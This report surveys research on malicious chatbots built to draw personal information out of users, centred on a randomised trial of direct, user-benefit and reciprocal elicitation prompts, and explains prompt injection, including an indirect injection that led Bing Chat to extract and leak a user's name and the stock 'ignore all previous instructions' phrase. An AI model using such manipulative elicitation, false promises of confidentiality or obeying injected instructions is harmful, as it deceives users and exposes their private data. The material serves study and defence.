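# Chatbots that draw personal information out of users, and prompt injection as a defence against them

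## How a chatbot can be set up to work against its user

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The company that trained the model is often not the one that runs the chatbot, and users usually cannot see the chatbot's instructions. Whoever writes those instructions can tell the model to help a shop's customers, or to draw out a user's name, employer, state of health or bank details. Researchers have built chatbots that draw out personal information and measured how much people told them, notably in a randomised trial published in 2025. A user might also be able to turn the model against the people running it through prompt injection, a technique that security specialists normally class as an attack.

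### What happens in one exchange

A chatbot's model receives a conversation as one long text, although the screen shows it as separate turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, illustrates this with a simple example. The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that come before the conversation, instructs the chatbot to be friendly and talk like a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Before the model receives these two messages, software turns them into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers to show where each message begins and whose it is. A final marker opens the assistant's turn. The model predicts a likely next token, the software adds it to the end of the sequence, and this repeats until the reply is complete. In this example, the reply explains in pirate dialect that a human can't eat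 any helicopters because they are flying machines.

If the software leaves out that last marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it. This happens because a chatbot's model is still a program for continuing text. Developers train it first on a huge body of general text and only afterwards on text laid out as dialogue.

When the user writes again, the process normally starts over. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the software has to send the full history with every request because by default the service keeps nothing from one request to the next. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation for up to an hour after its last use. Either way, everything the user types passes through the chatbot's own software on its way to the model. Whoever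 runs that software must have the text for the chatbot to work, and can easily keep a copy without any special tool.

They also have more control over the conversation than a user might suppose. The software can insert earlier replies into the history that the model did not write. On several current Claude models, it can also add a new system instruction partway through with the same authority as the original system prompt, so the model's instructions may change during a chat.

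### Provider, operator and user

The provider is the company or group that trains the language model and sets its basic rules. The operator builds a chatbot on that model and writes the system prompt. The user talks to the chatbot. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call those who develop on the company's platform "operators" and those who interact with what they build "users". OpenAI calls operators "developers". One company can be both provider and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

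The provider decides how the model should behave for all operators and users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can change. Providers also train their models to rank conflicting instructions, usually putting the provider's first, then the operator's, then the user's. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the text of every chat passes through them, and the provider can cut an operator off. Neither is true when an operator downloads a publicly released model and runs it elsewhere. For the randomised trial reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues downloaded models from Meta and Mistral and ran them at their own university for ethical reasons. A dishonest operator could do the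 same to avoid being detected or cut off by the provider.

An operator who runs the software sees the system prompt, the user's messages and the replies. The operator can also rewrite the instructions, swap one model for another and decide what happens to the stored text. The user sees only the replies and whatever else the operator displays. Even in the best-known products, the system prompt is often hidden. Anthropic publishes its chatbot's system prompts, but according to Lawfare, other laboratories keep theirs private. The user can change only the wording of their own messages, but those messages go into the same text as the operator's instructions.

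### What counts as personal information

In this report, personal information means anything about who a person is or how they live. Hobbies, favourite books and opinions about films are harmless. Birthdays, home towns, schools and employers are more sensitive, and health, debts and troubles at home are more sensitive still. Identity numbers, card details and passwords are the most damaging, because a stranger can use them to take money or open accounts. HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary of the trial by the research group that ran it, also includes emotional vulnerabilities among the things a long conversation can bring out. Forms don't collect these, but they may be very useful to someone planning a fraud.

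The scale is only rough. Minor facts can be combined, so a date of birth, a street and the name of a first pet may together answer a bank's security questions. The risk of revealing a fact also depends on the person. Most people regularly give their real name to strangers, but it may be what a whistleblower or a journalist who writes under a pen name most needs to protect.

### Three ways for a chatbot to work against its user

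In the simplest setup, users know they are talking to a chatbot, but its operator is dishonest. This report calls such a chatbot malicious. Zhan and colleagues made theirs using only system prompts, which are a few paragraphs of ordinary prose. The alternative, training the model further on specially prepared examples, costs more and requires access to the model itself. For comparison, they ran benign chatbots on the same models, with a default system prompt and no instruction to collect anything. The two kinds would look the same to a user until the malicious one started asking for personal information.

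Publishing a chatbot is not hard either. Zhan and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe and character.ai as platforms where outsiders can publish a chatbot with just a system prompt, and they report that the GPT Store has more than three million. That figure covers chatbots of every sort, so it shows how low the barrier is but isn't a count of malicious ones. On a hosted platform, how much of the conversation the chatbot's operator can read depends on the rules of the company that runs the platform.

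In a second arrangement, the operator presents the chatbot as a person, with a name and perhaps a photograph and a life story. The exchange is technically the same as the one described above, but a user who believes that a person is writing has no reason to think about system prompts. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes some of the cruder examples, such as accounts on X and Telegram that advertise services or join in political arguments. Operators can use the same method in frauds that go on for weeks.

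In the third arrangement, the operator can be honest, because the instructions come from a web page the chatbot reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Not what you've signed up for*, using Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. With the user's permission, the assistant could read whatever web page was open in the browser. The researchers hid instructions in a page of their own to get the user's real name. One of them then played the user and asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, then asked whether the user had plans for tomorrow, what kind of work the user did and, on hearing that the user was a journalist, whether the articles appeared under a pen name or a real one. The researchers had set the goal but had not scripted these questions. The model kept to the goal throughout the session and could try again if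 its first attempt failed.

OpenAI was the provider in that test and Microsoft the operator, and neither had done anything to collect the name. The instructions came from a fourth party, the person who wrote the page. Unlike a malicious operator, such an attacker does not have the conversation on their own computers, so they also need a way to get the name out. Greshake and colleagues showed that this was possible, for instance by putting the name in a link that the assistant urged the user to click. This was a demonstration in which researchers played both the attacker and the user. In an early survey of real web pages and e-mails, Securelist found plenty of text intended to influence language models, but no spam message or scam page that used it for a malicious purpose.

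### Prompt injection

Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat with a form of prompt injection, which is the use of text to make a model follow instructions other than its operator's. In September 2022, Riley Goodside instructed GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text from English into French. The text ordered the model to disregard its directions and produce a taunt, and GPT-3 did so. It produced the taunt again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that it should translate the text regardless. A day later, on 12 September, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that the trick mattered because companies were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed.

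A public example appeared within days. A recruitment start-up had released a Twitter bot that replied enthusiastically to any mention of remote work. The blog AI Weirdness records that users soon had it writing haiku about pigeons and threatening the President. When one user asked for its initial instructions, it replied that they were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. This is the most interesting result for anyone who suspects that a chatbot has a hidden purpose, because the reply revealed what the operator had set the bot up to do. However, the bot ran on a 2022 model, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots.

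These were cases of direct prompt injection, in which the new instructions arrive through the chat itself. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where the instructions arrive through material that the model reads, such as a web page, an e-mail or a document. A common example is a job applicant who adds invisible instructions to a CV so that any model screening it will recommend them, and Securelist found people who had done this.

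Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old way of attacking websites. The attacker types database code into a form, such as in the username field, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the data is never run as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how such models work.

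In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without a surname, says he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model treats all text the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight. These measures help, but the model still has no built-in distinction between commands and data.

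In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent who is speaking. They found that models judge this largely by how the text sounds, even though markers between messages show whose words are whose. When the sound and the marker disagree, models tend to go by the sound. Not every injection succeeds, however. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested ignored it at least 98 times in 100. The exception, a small open model, followed it about a quarter of the time. So the weakness is general, but how often a given attempt works depends heavily on the model.

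People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) wrote a separate article about the difference. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety rules that the provider built into the model, for example to obtain instructions for a weapon. A user can try it on a model with no operator or system prompt. Willison's definition of prompt injection, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere. A user who gets a shop's chatbot to write a film review has injected a prompt without bypassing any safety rule. A single message can attempt both.

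"Trusted" in that definition means trusted by the developer. The vocabulary comes from people who defend applications, who assume that the operator is honest and the danger comes from outside. When a chatbot is malicious, the user needs protection from the operator, but the model still receives both parties' words as one text. Users have already casually tried to exploit this. Securelist describes people who answer suspected bots with an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about tangerines, a habit so widespread that some now use the phrase to insult human opponents.

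If text can redirect the model, the person it is questioning might be able to redirect it too. In this report, defensive prompt injection means such an attempt by a person or organisation that somebody else's model has targeted. It could aim to stop the questions, expose the operator's instructions or reveal that a supposed person is a machine, and it might achieve one of these without the others. None of them would recover what the user has already typed, which the operator may have stored before the model replied.

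## Why people tell chatbots about themselves

People reveal a good deal about themselves to ordinary chatbots that have no instruction to collect personal information. A malicious chatbot exploits this habit, so anyone measuring what it extracts needs to know what people would have revealed anyway.

### What real conversations contain

Chat logs are private, so researchers mostly depend on logs that users have shared. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, used ShareGPT, a collection of about 50,000 ChatGPT histories that people had shared through a browser extension. They read 200 conversations closely and found identifying details in 106. They deliberately favoured conversations in which software had already flagged many such details, so the proportion doesn't apply to ChatGPT as a whole. The close reading is more useful for showing how users come to disclose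 these details. One user pasted e-mails about a housing complaint that included the names and phone numbers of both parties. Another asked for help with faulty code that contained two phone numbers irrelevant to the fault. A third set ChatGPT up as a therapist and revealed more specific details with each round of advice, although nobody was trying to draw them out.

WildChat is much larger, with a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector over 5,000 of the English conversations, and it flagged identifying details in more than 70%. But most of the hits were names of people and organisations, many users had asked for stories, and the detector cannot distinguish fictional characters from real people. It also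 missed sensitive details such as drug use and sexual preferences. When the researchers had GPT-4 label the conversations by topic, it found sensitive material of this sort in almost 15%.

The best evidence comes from people who did not know, while they were chatting, that a researcher would read their conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 300 regular users who requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and then donated them. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 825,000 exchanges. GPT-4o labelled them, and in a check its labels for personal data agreed with human labels 79% of the time. By its labels, 35% of conversations and 22% of exchanges contained personal data, defined broadly to include opinions and feelings as well as names and addresses.

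How often people disclosed personal data depended heavily on what they were using ChatGPT for. Personal data appeared in more than 35% of exchanges in which the user treated it as a companion, compared with 18–20% when it served as an adviser or assistant. About half of the conversations about health contained personal data, as did more than half of those about job applications and drafting e-mails, where the task calls for names and work histories. Over the period, the share of participants who disclosed something rose from between 60% and 70% to over 90%. Heavier use may explain part of this rise, since a single disclosure was enough for a participant to be counted.

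These counts cover only what people typed, but a reader can also infer things the user never stated. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They simulated the users so that they would know the right answers. One language model played each of 240 people profiled in an American health survey, and another played a supportive chatbot. A model then read the transcripts and guessed 21 facts about each person, such as age, occupation and psychiatric history. Its first guesses recovered a third of the average profile, or about seven facts. With three guesses per fact, it recovered 41%.

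Wang and colleagues also report that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental-health fact. This number makes the method look better than it is, because it allows three guesses and one of the facts, a distress score, has only three possible values. The simulated patients' conversations revealed about as many facts as transcripts of real counselling, nine on average, but they revealed the severity of depression three times as often and the speaker's sex much less often. The study is good evidence that a short, ordinary conversation supports many correct inferences, but weaker evidence about which ones a real user should worry about.

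### What users say they share

Users appear more cautious in surveys. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly, drawn from a representative sample of 3,270. Half said they removed sensitive details before typing, and most said they did not share sensitive data, though a few admitted sharing passwords. In *'AI is from the devil.'*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people, some of whom did not use chatbots. Users said they rarely shared identifiers or login details but often shared information about their health, lifestyle, standard of living and opinions.

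Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 American users which kinds of information they would be uncomfortable sharing with a chatbot. Most named credit card numbers (95%), social security numbers (91%) and medical information (70%), while far fewer named income (29%) or gender (11%). The researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, and the sample is younger and better educated than the US population, so the order of the items is more reliable than the exact percentages. The order suggests that people are much more wary of sharing information a thief could use directly than facts that describe them.

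### Why they answer

The usual explanation is that people weigh what they gain by disclosing something against what they risk, which researchers call the privacy calculus. Zhang and colleagues often heard this reasoning when they interviewed 19 chatbot users in 2023. One wanted advice on a CV and saw no way to get it without sharing the contents. Fifteen sometimes limited what they shared by leaving details out, replacing them or asking only general questions, and one gave a false weight when asking for diet advice. But the benefit is easier to see than the risk, because help arrives within seconds, while harm is uncertain and may never be traceable to the chat. Nine interviewees also felt that companies and governments already had their data, so one more disclosure hardly mattered.

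The gain can be emotional as well as practical. In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people talk online about either their feelings or plain facts, with a partner described as a chatbot or as a person. A person wrote all the replies. Talking about feelings had the same emotional and social effects under either description. If confiding in a chatbot brings the same relief as confiding in a person, people have a reason to do it, especially when the alternative is expensive. The 21 people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) had all used chatbots for mental-health support and described them as cheaper and easier to reach than a therapist.

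Reciprocity is a different mechanism, in which people respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own. Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a chatbot that 47 people used for three weeks. For some participants, the chatbot's small talk included experiences and feelings presented as its own but written by its designers. These participants disclosed more deeply than the others throughout the study. The groups were small, but the result matters here because the chatbot's sharing worked even though its makers gave up nothing. The randomised trial by Zhan and colleagues later tested a strategy built on the same tendency.

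Ordinary chatbots now do something similar without being designed to. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 26% of exchanges where ChatGPT used human-like language, such as expressions of sympathy, and in 20% of those where it did not. But the disclosures could also have prompted the human-like language, since someone who mentions a bereavement is likely to receive sympathy.

People also respond to how relevant a question seems. Gumusel and colleagues cite work by Belen-Saglam and others in which people were more sensitive about some kinds of information when the context gave no reason to ask for it, particularly in health care and finance. Giving a reason can help even when the reason is poor. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages to copy, an empty reason (needing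 to make copies) worked about as well as a real one, and both worked much better than none. When the favour was larger, the empty reason no longer helped. The experiment tested requests for favours, not personal information, so it is only weak evidence of how people respond to a chatbot's reason for asking a question.

Questions from chatbots have become routine. Karnam and colleagues report that the share of conversations in which users took up at least one suggestion or request from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. People who are used to giving chatbots extra details when asked have little reason to be suspicious when a malicious one asks for them.

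The sense of not being judged has stronger experimental support. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer health-screening questions from an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who thought it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. In *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (2026), Yildirim quotes the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor, who compares a chatbot to a stranger on a plane. People tell the stranger things they would keep from their friends, but Cranor points out that the stranger is unlikely to be recording the conversation.

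The evidence for politeness is the weakest. In 1999 Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney showed that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they gave the rating on that computer than on another computer or on paper. People who are polite to a computer in this way may also find it rude to leave its question unanswered, but the experiment did not test this. In the donated ChatGPT histories, only about 4% of users' messages contained words such as "please".

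People may sometimes share personal information without deciding to. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a chatbot for everyday tasks with documents that contained private details. The students concentrated on the task and gave privacy little thought until a warning panel appeared in a second session. The details were invented, so the students may have been less careful than they would have been with their own.

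### The privacy paradox

People's stated concern about privacy seems to conflict with their behaviour, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. Most of the Americans surveyed by Gumusel and colleagues were uncomfortable sharing medical information with a chatbot, yet health was the most common topic in the donated ChatGPT histories. These findings come from different people, so they can only suggest such a gap.

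In 2001, Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt asked 171 participants about their privacy preferences and then sent them to an online shop, where an animated sales bot questioned them. Most had said that privacy was important to them, but they still answered most of the bot's questions, including highly personal ones, and their stated concerns made little difference. The experiment took place long before language models, and the bot could only follow a script.

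The legal scholar Daniel Solove has argued that the privacy paradox is not a paradox. Surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while a decision to disclose concerns a particular fact, recipient and benefit. Someone who cares a lot about privacy can still sensibly describe a rash to a chatbot. Some of the chatbot evidence fits this view. People say they would not share card numbers or passwords, and by their own account they rarely do. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees called the exchange of data for help "a fair game".

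Zhang and colleagues disagree, because the users they interviewed often did not understand how ChatGPT worked or what control they had over their data. Fourteen of the 19 had never heard of the setting that stops OpenAI from training on their chats, and several thought ChatGPT worked by searching a database. The larger British survey also found that most regular users did not know that providers could train models on their data or that they could opt out. People may refuse a trade when researchers spell it out. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that Americans were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their personal data in return for personalised features, even those valued at $200.

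People's willingness to give up privacy also depends on which option they are given first. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would link purchases to their names, then offered to swap it for the other card. About half of those with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those with the $12 card gave up two dollars to become anonymous. If people put a fixed dollar value on privacy, the card they started with should not have mattered so much. Chatbots normally start users with the less private option.

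It can be reasonable to give a known provider personal information in exchange for the benefits of using its chatbot, although many users do so without knowing the terms. The same reasoning does not justify disclosure to a malicious chatbot, whose users may weigh the benefits and risks carefully and still misjudge them because they are mistaken about who will receive the information and why.

### What memory adds

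A single chat may reveal only a home town or a worry about work, but many chatbots now carry such facts from one conversation to the next. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this feature in ChatGPT using histories from 80 of the donors described above. They found 2,050 stored notes, covering 65 of those donors. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the notes. ChatGPT had made the rest without being asked, as OpenAI's rules allow when a detail might be useful later. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they could have missed some that were phrased differently.

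The study found personal data in the legal sense in 28% of the notes, and 52% described the user's state of mind, including wishes, beliefs and fears. One example records the user's name and a fear of failure in major career decisions. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive facts such as health information unless the user asks, but 35% of participants had health information in their notes. Most notes closely followed what users had typed, but others were guesses. Yildirim describes a user who asked for bands similar to Nirvana and got a note saying they liked Nirvana.

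These notes come from an older version of the feature. Since June 2026, according to Yildirim, ChatGPT has combined past conversations into a profile that it keeps up to date. Users can read a summary, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may leave out information the system holds. OpenAI also uses memories to choose advertisements for users who have personalised advertising switched on, though it says advertisers cannot see those memories.

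A chatbot's memory feature affects privacy because it combines what a user discloses in separate chats. A user who mentions an illness in March and an employer in June may never have meant to tell anyone both. Users can at least inspect and delete what the feature has saved. A malicious operator who keeps the text of every chat can build the same kind of profile later, and its users would have no saved memories to inspect.

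## The randomised trial of chatbots told to collect personal data

Zhan and colleagues at King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València ran a randomised trial to measure how much more personal data a malicious chatbot collects than an ordinary one. They presented it in August 2025 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They randomly assigned people to chatbots that looked identical on screen but had different instructions and ran on different models. Without random assignment, trusting or talkative people might have chosen the friendlier chatbots, and the researchers could not have separated the chatbots' effects from differences between their users.

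### Twelve chatbots

The researchers used four system prompts with each of three language models, making twelve chatbots. The benign prompt, the default, told the model to chat with users. The direct prompt told it to ask openly for personal information throughout the conversation. The user-benefit prompt had the chatbot deal with the user's request before asking for personal information. The reciprocal prompt added a social element. The chatbot offered sympathy and support, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and promised confidentiality, which it could not provide because the operator sees every message.

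Zhan and colleagues predicted that the malicious versions would collect more personal data than the benign one and that the user-benefit version would collect the most. They also expected people to see the reciprocal version as the least risky of the malicious ones, and a larger model to collect more data than a smaller one without arousing more suspicion.

The two small models were Mistral 7B and the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each takes up less than 20 gigabytes, so an attacker could run it without a server. The third model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which takes up about 130 gigabytes. All three had built-in safeguards against misuse, but these did not stop the researchers from building the chatbots.

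### Who took part and what they knew

The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were adults who had used a chatbot before and had a long record of satisfactory work on the site. The researchers removed 60 people who failed an attention check, 30 who hardly interacted with their chatbot and 8 who gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire. That left 502, aged 19 to 75, mostly from Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. Between 40 and 45 people used each chatbot. The groups had similar scores for concern about privacy, attitudes to security and inclination to return favours, so differences in these attitudes are unlikely to explain the results.

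Participants who knew the purpose of the trial would have been on their guard, so the researchers used what they call an incomplete disclosure protocol. The information sheet and consent form truthfully described a study of people's experience of talking to a chatbot, but left out the main point. At the end, the researchers explained the full purpose and let participants withdraw themselves and their data. Their university's ethics board approved the procedure.

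Participants opened a web page, entered their Prolific ID and chatted about any subject they liked, with a few sample questions to help them start. They then rated the chatbot on five-point scales for things such as privacy risk, trust and the relevance of its questions. The chat and questionnaire together took about 20 minutes and paid $4. A sample of 60 conversations that the researchers later examined averaged about 27 turns.

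### How the researchers counted disclosures

The researchers searched the conversations for personal information using NuExtract, a language model specialised in extracting specified facts from free text. They gave it 103 categories drawn from privacy laws, official guidelines and earlier research, ranging from names to credit card numbers. Each participant's score was the number of items NuExtract found in their conversation. A hobby and an illness each add one to the score, so a high score means someone revealed a lot but not necessarily anything sensitive.

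One of the researchers also coded the 60 sampled conversations by hand. They measured how well the two sets of results matched with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. NuExtract's kappa with the human coder was 0.818, compared with 0.32 for Presidio, an older Microsoft tool for detecting personal data. A kappa of 0.818 is good enough for comparing groups if NuExtract makes similar mistakes in all of them. Zhan and colleagues say they used NuExtract to compare groups rather than to establish exact totals.

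The scores did not follow a bell curve, so the researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants by how much they revealed and tests whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Comparing the four strategies gave a test statistic of 218.96. Dividing that by 501, one less than the number of participants, shows that about 44% of the variation in ranks is associated with the strategy, a large effect for an experiment on behaviour. The researchers then compared each pair of strategies using Dunn's test, correcting for the increased chance that at least one of the six comparisons would look significant by luck.

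### What people revealed

Every malicious strategy collected more personal data than the benign one (p < 0.001). Most people who talked to a benign chatbot revealed almost nothing that NuExtract counted. The direct and user-benefit strategies collected the most, with no significant difference between them, so the prediction that user-benefit would collect more than any other strategy failed. The reciprocal strategy collected significantly less than either of these but significantly more than the benign one.

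Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions or income less often, but the trial doesn't show whether this was because they held back or because the chatbots seldom asked. Much of what the malicious chatbots collected was information that many people would tell a stranger.

In 85% of their conversations, the benign chatbots rarely asked for personal information, so the trial largely compared chatbots that asked with chatbots that did not. This makes the gap between the malicious and benign chatbots less surprising. The result for the direct version is more informative, because its instructions included no persuasion techniques and it still collected as much as any other version. Asking was enough to get a great deal of personal information from people.

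It is harder to say whether offering help first makes a difference. The direct chatbots had no instruction to help first, but in 54% of their conversations they met the user's request before asking for personal information. Many people in the two groups therefore had much the same experience, which Zhan and colleagues suggest may be why the results were so close.

The reason the reciprocal chatbots collected less is unclear. The researchers coded how often each chatbot asked for personal information and found no significant difference between the malicious strategies. People didn't refuse the reciprocal chatbot more often either, at least with the largest model, where they answered 88% of its questions and 84% of the user-benefit chatbot's. Perhaps it asked for fewer details at a time, or its sympathetic replies took up more of the conversation.

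### What people thought of the chatbots

Participants felt better about the reciprocal chatbots' questions than about those of the direct and user-benefit chatbots. They thought the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and found their questions less relevant and less justified than those of the benign and reciprocal chatbots. They also saw the direct and user-benefit chatbots as a greater risk to privacy. Differences in trust were smaller. Participants trusted the direct chatbots less than both the benign and reciprocal ones. They trusted the user-benefit chatbots less than the benign ones, but not less than the reciprocal ones.

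Zhan and colleagues found no significant difference between the reciprocal and benign chatbots in how much people trusted them or in how relevant and justified their questions seemed. They planned the trial to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one. The similarity is still striking, because only the reciprocal chatbot had instructions to collect personal information.

In the slides for their conference talk, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI (CAI) Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) quote several people who used the reciprocal version. One compared it to chatting with a friend on a messaging app and planned to act on its advice. Another noticed that it was asking for personal information but didn't mind, because the questions were polite and not too sensitive. A minority of participants found the chatbot's stories about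 other people artificial.

The second of those comments complicates a claim by Jose Such, one of the researchers, in AlphaGalileo's *Beware of IA chatbots!*, a press release about the trial. Such says that people notice something odd about some strategies but not about those that exploit the social side of conversation. HASP Lab also reports that many participants did not realise the chatbot was steering them towards personal topics. The ratings are good evidence that the reciprocal chatbot's questions bothered people less, but weaker evidence that people failed to notice them, since a person can notice a question and see no harm in it.

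### Chatbots compared with a form

An operator could also ask for personal information on an ordinary web form. To compare the two methods, Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people and promised them a chat with a chatbot. They first asked these people for some details on a form, in return for a more personalised experience, and made clear that giving them was optional. The form had 14 fields, including age, city, income and religion, and an open question about anything else that might help. The chat never took place, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

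Only 12 of the 50 people (24%) gave any information. The researchers compared them with two groups from the main trial that had used the largest model. In the user-benefit group, 39 of 40 people had disclosed something, and in the reciprocal group 40 of 43. The claim that more than 90% of people disclosed personal information to malicious chatbots comes from these two groups. The researchers chose them because their chatbots were the most successful at getting people to disclose, so the percentage may well be lower for malicious chatbots in general.

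The paper also contrasts a 6% response to the form with more than 80% for the chatbots, but the 6% is the proportion of people who filled in every field, while the 80% is the average proportion of a chatbot's questions that people answered. The comparable figure for the form would be the proportion of all its fields that people filled in. Three people completed the whole form and nine completed part of it, so that figure must lie between 6% and 24%, still far below the chatbots' result.

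The answers also differed in depth. Three people used the form's open question, to say that they liked country music, liked travel, or loved family and books. In the two chatbot groups, more than 90% of people volunteered something the form's fields did not cover, such as details about relatives or health problems. One person asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, and it responded with questions about the relationship. The participant told it that the couple had met at 16 and planned to marry in August, and that the participant's mother opposed the match. The mother had not agreed to the sharing of this information, and Zhan and colleagues point out that users often give away information about friends and family as well as themselves.

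The form group was not part of the original random assignment, and its members were somewhat less likely to work full-time than those in the main trial. That difference could hardly explain a gap between 24% and more than 90%. The design of the form probably matters more. It showed people the whole request at once and gave them a button to continue without answering. In a chat, the questions arrive a few at a time, usually related to what the user has just said, and declining means ignoring a question or explicitly refusing to answer. The researchers didn't test a form that asked one question at a time or a chatbot with a button for skipping questions, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to conversation itself.

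### False and partial answers

NuExtract counted false details along with true ones. In the questionnaire, people who had used the direct or user-benefit version were significantly more likely to say they had given the chatbot false or incomplete information. Those who had used the reciprocal version were no more likely to say so than those who had used the benign one.

To see whether these reports were reliable, the researchers randomly sampled 70 people who said they had given false information and 70 who said they had not, and compared their conversations with Prolific's records of details such as age, gender and country. Many had told the chatbot nothing that could be checked this way. Among those who said they had lied, the researchers could check 41 and confirmed false details in 40. A few cases were obvious without records, such as a participant who asked the chatbot to call them "Mr.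 T". Among those who said they had been truthful, the researchers could check 20, and the details matched for 17. The reports were therefore right in 57 of the 61 cases they could check, or 93%.

Of the 40 people with confirmed false details, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a user-benefit one, 4 to a reciprocal one and 3 to a benign one. The direct and user-benefit versions account for 82.5% of the people who lied, which does not mean that 82.5% of their users lied. The low number for the benign chatbots is unsurprising, because they seldom asked for anything to lie about. The reciprocal chatbots are a fairer comparison, as they asked about as often as the direct ones. The numbers are small, but a difference between 4 and 16 is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits what people reported in the questionnaire. The check covered only basic facts, so it cannot show whether people were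 equally honest about their health or income.

These participants decided on their own to protect themselves by lying. Lying takes no technical knowledge and works whichever model the chatbot uses. The operator gets a wrong age or employer and can't easily tell which records to discard. People also lie when no chatbot is involved. All three who completed every field of the researchers' form gave false information, as did one of the nine who completed part of it.

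Lying to a chatbot has two weaknesses as a defence. Someone who lies while asking for help may get worse help, such as diet advice based on a false weight. The more serious weakness is that people lie when they are suspicious, and the reciprocal chatbot aroused little suspicion. Users found it the most agreeable of the malicious chatbots and were least likely to protect themselves from it.

Leaving out details also gives users only limited protection. In their slides, Zhan and colleagues warn that even partial or false information can be revealing, because a reader may be able to infer the rest. A user who withholds an employer's name but describes the job, the town and the journey to work may still have revealed who the employer is.

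False answers can also make studies of ordinary chat logs less reliable, including those that found personal data in a large share of conversations, because researchers usually cannot check whether what users disclosed is true. The error is probably small with benign chatbots, since few people in the trial reported lying to them, but Zhan and colleagues advise caution with any conclusion about users' behaviour that is based on logs alone.

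### What "most effective" means

Zhan and colleagues' results show that the reciprocal chatbots did not collect the most information. A reader could easily think they did, because the abstract describes strategies based on the social nature of privacy as the most effective. Desmarais (2025) made this mistake in the Euronews article *'Malicious' AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, reporting that chatbots offering empathy or emotional support had extracted the most.

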